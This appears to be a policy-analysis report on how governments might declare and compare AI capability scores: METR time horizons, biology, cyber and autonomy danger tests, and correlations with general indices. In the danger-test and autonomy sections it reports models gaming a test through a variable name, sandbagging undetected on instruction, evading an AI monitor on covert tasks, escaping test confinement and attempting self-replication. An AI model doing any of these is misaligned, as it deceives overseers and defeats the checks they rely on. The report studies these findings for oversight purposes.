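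METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. In one, models had to design tests of AI that METR's researchers might use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, gives an explanation that many researchers suspect is right. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check success, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong.

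Even there the models are improving. METR calls Claude Opus 5.5's performance on the design task "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, partly because so few such tasks exist.

Pre-release testing of individual models has also become less extensive. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task and information from Anthropic. A government that wanted to declare a horizon for an unreleased model would probably face the same shortage of suitable tasks.

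### How much the number depends on the analyst

METR has published how much its horizon estimates change under different but reasonable analytical choices. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. Fitting other S-shaped curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Five machine-learning research problems caused most of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

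Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. In one experiment, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The fitted logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper. A state that declared only the 50% figure could thus report a decline after its model had improved.

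The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about three times the true length of the task, and 80% of researchers' estimates within four times. The longest task times are probably too high, because errors that raise a time also make it more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. METR's averages also leave out attempts in which people failed, which can bias the horizons downward. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted those attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

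METR replies that reasonable choices generally leave the results inside its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Nguyen and Fithian question the more basic assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and use more flexible curves instead. An analysis by Moss, which Zhao also describes, allows tasks of equal human length to differ in difficulty for an AI. That change alone moves the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, so the 80% figure may be less reliable than the 50% figure, even though it sounds more useful.

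A model might succeed less often on longer tasks because every extra hour brings another chance of error, or because long tasks more often contain something it cannot do at all. Zhao proves that the usual curve of success against task length, however precisely METR measures it, cannot rule out a rising risk of failure as a model works through a task. A rival therefore cannot tell from a declared horizon what would happen if the other side let its model run for longer.

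The trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that factor equals a little over four months of progress. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

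### Horizons on real work

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks its employees gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

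By these numbers, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is two or three hours, perhaps a fifteenth of the working week measured for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new suite. The writer Ramez Naam found a larger gap at 80%. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates that METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google, according to Faisal. Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these are less fair because they compare the companies' data with an estimate for the strongest model available on 1 September.

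There are reasons to discount even those. Naam inferred the horizons on his side of the comparison from scores on the Epoch index; METR did not measure them. Moss's analysis suggests that METR's own 80% figures are very sensitive to method. Some of employees' requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfill. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would shorten the 80% horizon drastically and the 50% horizon much less.

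Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. The 50% horizon, however, may have kept pace with that trend. With the illustrative slope of 0.7, the rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to a horizon about four and a half times as long, or a doubling about every three months. A different slope or a change in what employees asked for would alter this result.

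Still, the gap in level seems real. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's warnings about context and messiness imply a gap of this kind, and Naam credits METR with trying to close it. Naam had little data on Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

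### Hours as a unit for governments

Cotra considers human time the most useful way to make test results intuitive, and it would be even more useful among diplomats, since a minister can picture a day's work without knowing the statistics behind the estimate. Hours need no reference model, and "twice as long" has a plain meaning. Differences in hours also convert easily into a lead in months. If one country's best model has a horizon of 40 hours and another's has 20, the second country is one doubling behind, or about 3.6 months at the current pace.

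Hours are also easy to misread because they are a familiar unit. An official who reads "40 hours" will probably imagine a machine working alone from Monday to Friday. The length of a task in hours also depends on which experts are timed, so if the Chinese and American governments each timed their own engineers on their own tasks, their hours would not be equivalent. The testing software matters even when the tasks stay the same. When METR moved its old suite to new software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, though both changes were within the margin of error. The two governments could share one suite and one set of human times, but they would then have to trust each other not to train models on the tasks.

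A time horizon from METR's suite describes only work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but horizons of different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A state could truthfully declare a short horizon and still have excellent AI for designing drugs or reading satellite images, while a state with a long horizon might have nothing comparable in either field.

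## Dangerous-capability scores for biology, cyber and autonomy

A foreign government cannot tell from a model's time horizon on software tasks whether the model could help a terrorist make a pathogen or take over a power company's network. Developers and government institutes test for such abilities separately, and developers publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

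The tests are useful mainly for ruling out dangers. If a model cannot do something that every attacker would need to do, its developer can set that danger aside until the next model. The developer learns much less when a model succeeds, because a test covers only part of what a real attack would take, and most of the problems with these scores in 2026 involve models that succeed.

### Biology: exams and experiments

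The harm here is a deliberate epidemic or a chemical attack. The two developers with the most detailed public results, OpenAI and Anthropic, divide the risk into two levels in nearly the same way. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and the higher one if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the lower level concerns someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree, and the higher level concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

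Early tests for the lower level were simple exams. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is called a proxy because the questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. But a model can do well on them by recalling what it has read, and that knowledge alone does not make a competent virologist.

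The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, from the non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators, is closer to laboratory practice. Virologists wrote its 322 questions, some with images, about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker earns credit only by picking all the true ones and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%, while Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 56%.

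Marking a question correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly makes the experts look worse than they are. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or 22%. A model that scores 58% needs about 90% on each statement, since 0.9⁵ is 59%. The model is still clearly ahead, but its lead is about 16 points per statement, compared with 36 points per question.

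Refusals further complicate the score, because developers train their models to decline dangerous questions and a model may know the answer to a question it declines. OpenAI therefore also reports an upper estimate that counts refusals as correct, which raises Astra's score to 63%. SecureBio tested a pre-release version, left out the refused questions and got 57.8%. On a different test, with 60 unpublished questions about hands-on know-how, Astra scores below the experts' 80% if refusals count as wrong (63%) and above it if they count as right (90%).

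The test's name doesn't fully specify what was run, either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 279-question version but gives results only for the 107 questions that need no images. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems right, but two governments comparing declarations might think they matter.

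An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, whereas a knowledge test puts questions to the model itself. The largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and blocked AI for the other 76. The models ran without the usual filters for dangerous content.

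The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference reached statistical significance in the full sample. The clearest gap was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's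 chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers designed it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, and with numbers that small the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since better models and better-trained users would probably do more.

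Even so, the trial is the best evidence that knowledge tests and uplift trials measure different things. The researchers chose the models partly for their strong results on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the models already outscored experts on such tests, but novices using them still struggled. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one task, and participants' trust in them fell between the second and eighth weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

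An eight-week trial is too slow for companies that release a new model every month or two, so most trials leave out laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices to take computer-based tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which participants wrote a laboratory plan. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that report, people who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, and nobody produced a complete plan. Users of Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than users of its successor, so the noise is probably large. These trials also measure help with writing, whereas most of the Cambridge novices failed at the bench work.

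Testing for the higher level, a new kind of weapon, is harder because nobody can write down the correct answers before the discovery is made. OpenAI has models predict the results of experiments, mostly unpublished, on proteins and viruses, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four of these tests. The thresholds are rough, since OpenAI set them largely from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In an older test that OpenAI is now retiring, some versions of the model used the name of a variable in the testing software to work out how many of the answer options were correct.

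On a comparable test, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and the model matched the best of them. Anthropic still judged it to be below the higher threshold because human reviewers found that it rarely had new ideas, reassured users about obstacles until challenged, and made errors that only specialists would catch. Biologists rated its help at 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic had called the same threshold decision for the preceding model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, noted that Anthropic's newest automated test for this threshold dated from May.

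*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's November exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which experts had 16 hours per problem. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the threshold had not been crossed but asked what score would have crossed it, a fair question that a government reading such a declaration would also ask.

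### Cyber: from puzzles to whole attacks

OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. Testers can approximate these more closely than an epidemic because the target is software. They can build a copy of it, and the model can attack the copy directly, without a novice carrying out its instructions.

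The basic test of cyber capability is a puzzle called capture the flag. Testers hide a short text in a computer system, and the model earns credit by finding a weakness and retrieving the text. Before April 2025 no model could solve the expert-level puzzles of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

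AISI also converts puzzle results into time horizons. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the newest models were starting to exceed the limits of AISI's tests, with results near 100%. OpenAI has retired its own set of puzzles because it was saturated.

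Each puzzle tests a single skill, but an intruder has to combine many, so AISI built simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

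Success on such networks can arrive suddenly because small gains in reliability compound over many steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attempts. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30%, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%. The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning than the number of completed attacks. A state that declared only completed attacks would have reported nothing until the spring of 2026.

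A simulated network gives a realistic picture of a real one only if somebody plays the defenders, such as the staff who investigate alarms at a bank. OpenAI avoided some of this problem by testing Astra on real products in a laboratory, where experts supervised but could not give hints. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, then needed 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release, because the first copy lacked some of the release's protections. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

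Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra independently, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own. The two groups may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given the model more computing resources, since up to 64 copies ran in parallel at its highest effort setting.

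Models may also recall answers from their training data. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded by recalling a different one. On a new version that OpenAI built from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol.

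Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Mythos 5.1 and reported an average of 11.8 marks out of 16 per flaw, or 74%. Some of the gap between 74% and 100% comes from the scoring method. OpenAI allows five attempts at each flaw, pools the marks, and awards full marks if any attempt gains full control, while Anthropic averages over single attempts. If attempts were independent, a model with a 60% chance of gaining full control on each attempt would earn full marks on 99% of the flaws under OpenAI's rule.

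In September, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyber, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers but noted that the model was getting closer to the upper one. Each company wrote its own definitions, so the labels alone don't show which model is more dangerous.

### Autonomy: copying itself and doing research

The original fear about autonomy was that an AI might copy itself to computers its developers did not control and keep running there. AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, splits this into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's files out of where they are stored, starting a copy elsewhere, and keeping it going. It contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 groups, or on nine when AISI counted only the hardest version of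 each. AISI concluded that no model yet posed a credible threat, since the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

Splitting the process up makes the tests safe to run but leaves the whole chain untested. Because the chances multiply, as with the 32 steps, a model that manages each part most of the time might rarely manage all of them in a row. It might also find a route that the testers never divided into parts. The score also measures only ability, and a model that could copy itself may have no tendency to do so.

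Some of the 2026 system cards address the same concern with tests of whether models can escape confinement or evade monitoring. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges that involved breaking through software like that in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra succeeded on ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Anthropic measured how often a model could carry out a covert task without alerting a second AI that was monitoring it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 14% with it on. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15%, against a weaker monitor.

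The second fear is that AI will take over AI research. A laboratory whose models design their own successors might produce dangerous systems faster than anyone could test or regulate them. Anthropic extends this concern to other fields, including weapons development, and mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Its threshold is met if models either could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

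Testers can check the first condition by giving models research tasks. OpenAI collected 41 bugs from its own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which is below the level OpenAI would treat as high risk. Anthropic gives a model the company's records as they stood on a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. It estimates that a model able to fully replace its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. METR worked with Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it particularly impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, though METR thought its training might have been optimised for such tasks. On open-ended research, METR found it below expert level. In November, METR judged that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

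Anthropic no longer runs its longer list of automated research tests, because recent models have passed the highest human scores on many of them. For the second condition, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, computed from internal test results. Mythos 5.1 scored 162 (95% interval 158 to 169), about the same as its two predecessors. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend upwards once and that progress had since continued at the old rate.

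The danger score for AI research is partly a general capability index, and the overlap is hard to avoid. The main skills of AI research are programming, mathematics and the ability to finish long tasks, which general tests already cover. If AI is speeding up research, the models improve faster and the index rises more steeply. A government would therefore use the same chart to judge whether a rival was approaching this danger and whether it was pulling ahead.

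The slope can mislead, because more chips or staff would also steepen it. Self-reports are no more reliable. Anthropic's technical staff estimated in the spring that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that it sped up overall progress less than twofold, and METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic tried to separate the causes of the speed-up. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. That pace is uncomfortably close to the sustained doubling that Anthropic had not seen in September. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's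 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

### Baselines, realism and effort

Readers can judge what a dangerous-capability score implies about real harm only if they know how well people do on the same task, how closely the test resembles the real activity, and how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. The weak points of these tests differ between biology, cyber and autonomy.

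| Score | Human comparison | Conditions | What may hold the score down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 36 virologists | Written questions | Refusals |
| Laboratory uplift trial | A group with only the internet | Real bench, harmless virus, materials supplied | Novices' skill with AI |
| Simulated network | Estimated expert hours | A copy of a company's systems | Limits on computing |
| Self-replication | None needed | Parts of the process, tested separately | Number of tries, unfamiliar tools |
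| Research automation | The company's own staff | The company's own work | Short tasks, thin supply of hard ones |

The human comparison matters most in biology. Readers can't interpret a score of 58% on the virology questions without knowing what virologists score, and the comparison groups are small. OpenAI sets several of its comparison scores at the 80th percentile of experts. For one test it had 12 experts, so the comparison score depends on two or three people. In cyber, human results matter less, because an attack that works is dangerous whether or not an expert could have done it faster. For research automation, the laboratory's own researchers are a good comparison group, but only the laboratory can observe them.

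Realistic tests are easiest to run in cyber. Biologists cannot run one, because nobody may make a dangerous pathogen to see whether a novice could, and tests with harmless substitutes differ from the real task by an unknown amount. In AI research, the realistic setting is the company's everyday work, and Anthropic relied most on its staff's experience of using Mythos 5.1, which did not seem close to replacing them. That evidence is realistic, but a foreign government could hardly check it.

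A model looks safer in every field when testers fail to draw out its full abilities. To get round refusals, developers test "helpful-only" versions that they have not trained to decline dangerous requests, though Anthropic found that its helpful-only model still occasionally refused. AISI based its cyber trend on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a tester who allowed more might get further. For these reasons, OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound.

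OpenAI also reported that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, but a state could give a model the same instruction before an inspection. A low score would then reflect the instruction rather than the model's capabilities.

Saturation also weakens the tests. Once a model passes all of them, the developer can no longer use them to rule the danger out. OpenAI was in that position with Astra in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". After further testing, OpenAI concluded by September that Astra had them. The question remains open in biology. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help a novice, and treats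 it as if it could. OpenAI treats Astra the same way and adds that further laboratory trials might change its assessment. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on its abilities.

A declaration that an ability "cannot be ruled out" may thus mean that the model is dangerous or only that the test has become too easy, and readers in other countries would need the underlying results to tell which. Most of the tests that are still hard enough are slow or expensive. They include laboratory trials that about one novice in 17 completes, attacks on fully hardened systems, and research problems that take weeks and whose answers a computer cannot check.

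## Do the two kinds of score carry different information?

For general-purpose language models compared over several years, a general index can mostly be used to estimate danger scores, because scores on most tests, including tests of dangerous abilities, rise together. A state could cite this relationship to justify declaring only its index and keeping its biology and cyber results to itself. But such estimates are much less reliable for two leading models released in the same month, and they don't work at all for AI systems built only for biology.

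### Scores on ordinary tests move together

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that they rank models in exactly the same order, and 0 means that a model's result on one test doesn't help predict its result on the other. Epoch AI compared the tests in its database pair by pair and found a median correlation of 0.73. Correlations were nearly as high between tests from different fields as between tests from the same field.

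*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a fuller set of scores, which Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Ninety-six model settings had results on all twelve tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that could account for the pattern of scores. Only one factor was clearly larger than random data would produce, and a single weighted sum of the twelve scores captured 79% of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and ten tests, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variation.

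Zhu's other exercise is closer to what a foreign government would do with a declared index. Zhu hid one test at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four tests of professional and office work, a plain average of the other tests accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. Using more than one number helped only slightly, and under two of the four prediction methods it made the predictions worse. But none of the twelve tests concerns biological weapons or hacking, so these results cover only the first half of the argument.

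### Danger tests follow the same pattern

The best-known evidence for the other half is *Safetywashing* (2024). Ren, Basart and colleagues suspected that many tests presented as measures of safety really measured general capability, so that a company could describe an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score, which was the sum of its results on twelve general tests, weighted to separate the models as much as possible. This score captured 71% of the variation in those results. They then correlated it with results on a range of safety tests, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

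The correlations with the proxy were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. The paper prints them with a minus sign because it counts a wrong answer as the safe one. The danger tests therefore tracked general capability about as closely as the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams, track each other, which Ren and colleagues give as a correlation of about 0.82.

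That result is less surprising given that the proxy is a multiple-choice exam in technical subjects, and that the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest that anyone could then download. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis version of Epoch's index, which estimates four separate skills per model, also put the proxy's biology and chemistry questions on the same axis as graduate-level science questions and the FrontierMath problems. The questions on dangerous biology therefore seem to test mostly science ability.

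The danger tests of 2026 measure more than knowledge, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 calculation for them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a rough check for cyber, because it gives results for the same models in several fields. The first column of figures below is the equally weighted average of the software, science and mathematics results.

| Model | Average without cyber | Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Building exploits (ExploitBench) |
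|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90.1 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.3 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.6 | 39.3 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | 32 (estimated) | no result |

The average correlates with each cyber test at about 0.95, which strongly supports the argument. But the sample is only five models, and much of the correlation comes from the gap between the two Chinese models and the three American ones. Among the American models, the index predicts cyber scores less well. GPT-5.5 is only three points ahead of Opus 4.8 on average, but it is 22 points ahead on the puzzles and less than three ahead on building exploits. The two cyber tests also rank GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in opposite orders.

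### What a correlation leaves out

A high correlation leaves more room for surprises than most people expect. If an index and a danger score correlate at r, the index accounts for a share r² of the variation in the danger score and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. At r = 0.9 the unexplained share is 19%, and at r = 0.5 it is 75%. For the 2024 biology result it is 23%, and for chemistry 34%. (Those are rank correlations, so the shares refer to variation in the models' ranking.)

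The typical size of a prediction error shrinks more slowly still. It is √(1 − r²) times the error from guessing the average danger score for every model. That comes to 87% at r = 0.5 and 44% at r = 0.9, so even an excellent correlation cuts the error by only a little more than half.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. In a primary school, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both grow with age, but height barely predicts vocabulary among the ten-year-olds. Similarly, models from 2026 do much better than models from 2019 at almost everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate if the sample spans those years.

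If the danger score rises in a straight line with the index, and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, the correlation within a narrower group is:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation over the whole period, and u is the spread of index values in the narrow group as a fraction of the spread over the whole period. If r is 0.9 and the index values of one month's leading models are a quarter as spread out as those of all models from the past few years, then r′ is 0.46. The index then leaves 79% of the variation in the leading models' danger scores unexplained, compared with 19% for all models. The share is larger because the leading models differ less in general ability while the scatter stays the same.

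Real data suggest that this happens, but not how much. Epoch AI warns that METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5, will correlate with almost anything for this reason. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every test, that factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true fall could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open models and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size in that study lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

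*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) groups models by period instead. The average correlation between four tests was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 among four models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. With only four models in the later group, a single unusual one could cause the drop. Saturation would also lower the correlation, because scores bunched near 100% differ mostly by chance.

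Correlations also cannot reveal anything about an ability that no model has yet. The ADeLe Team, which proposes describing models by 18 separate abilities, points out that factor analysis will not find a capability that a whole generation of models lacks. Until April 2026 no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, so completed attacks could not have correlated with any index. Data from before then could not cover the first success, which is what a neighbouring government would most want to hear about.

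A general capability index is a good guide to whether a country's best model has become more dangerous since last year, but a poor guide to which of two countries' newest models is better at hacking.

### Models with uneven profiles

Not all of the variation in scores that the main factor misses is noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a search for a second factor in the data behind its index. Epoch kept tests created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, and extracted the weighted sums of scores that captured the most variation. The first sum accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every test shown. The second was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tests of operating a computer, doing office tasks and running a factory in a video game,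 and negative weight to tests of understanding video and the hardest mathematics.

A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude". Five Anthropic models scored highest on this second factor, and five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, scored lowest. At least part of the difference has lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models still do better on software than their general index implies, but that their shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

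The explanation for the factor matters more to a government than its size. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, a developer can improve a model at every task by raising one underlying ability. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Test scores look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the second factor as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

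If the correlation between index and danger scores is contingent, it is a product of the market, and a government could obtain a model that doesn't follow it. A defence ministry might pay for a model that is excellent at breaking into networks and mediocre at everything else. That model would have a low general index and a high cyber score. The studies above would not have detected such a model, because they all draw on models from companies that sell to the general public.

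Even commercial models depart from the pattern. The clearest case in cyber is Kimi K3, the Chinese model that ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 gained full control of the target on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest American models did so on 20 on average. On the 32-step simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 may be unusually weak at hacking, or its developer may have tuned it to the public tests that make up general indices. Either way, a government that inferred K3's hacking ability from its third place would have greatly overestimated it.

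GLM-5.2 differs in the other direction, since CAISI matched it to a newer model on cyber skills than on overall ability. The cyber result also depends on the test. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 equals Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated network. AISI cautions that these results do not support conclusions about abilities other than cyber.

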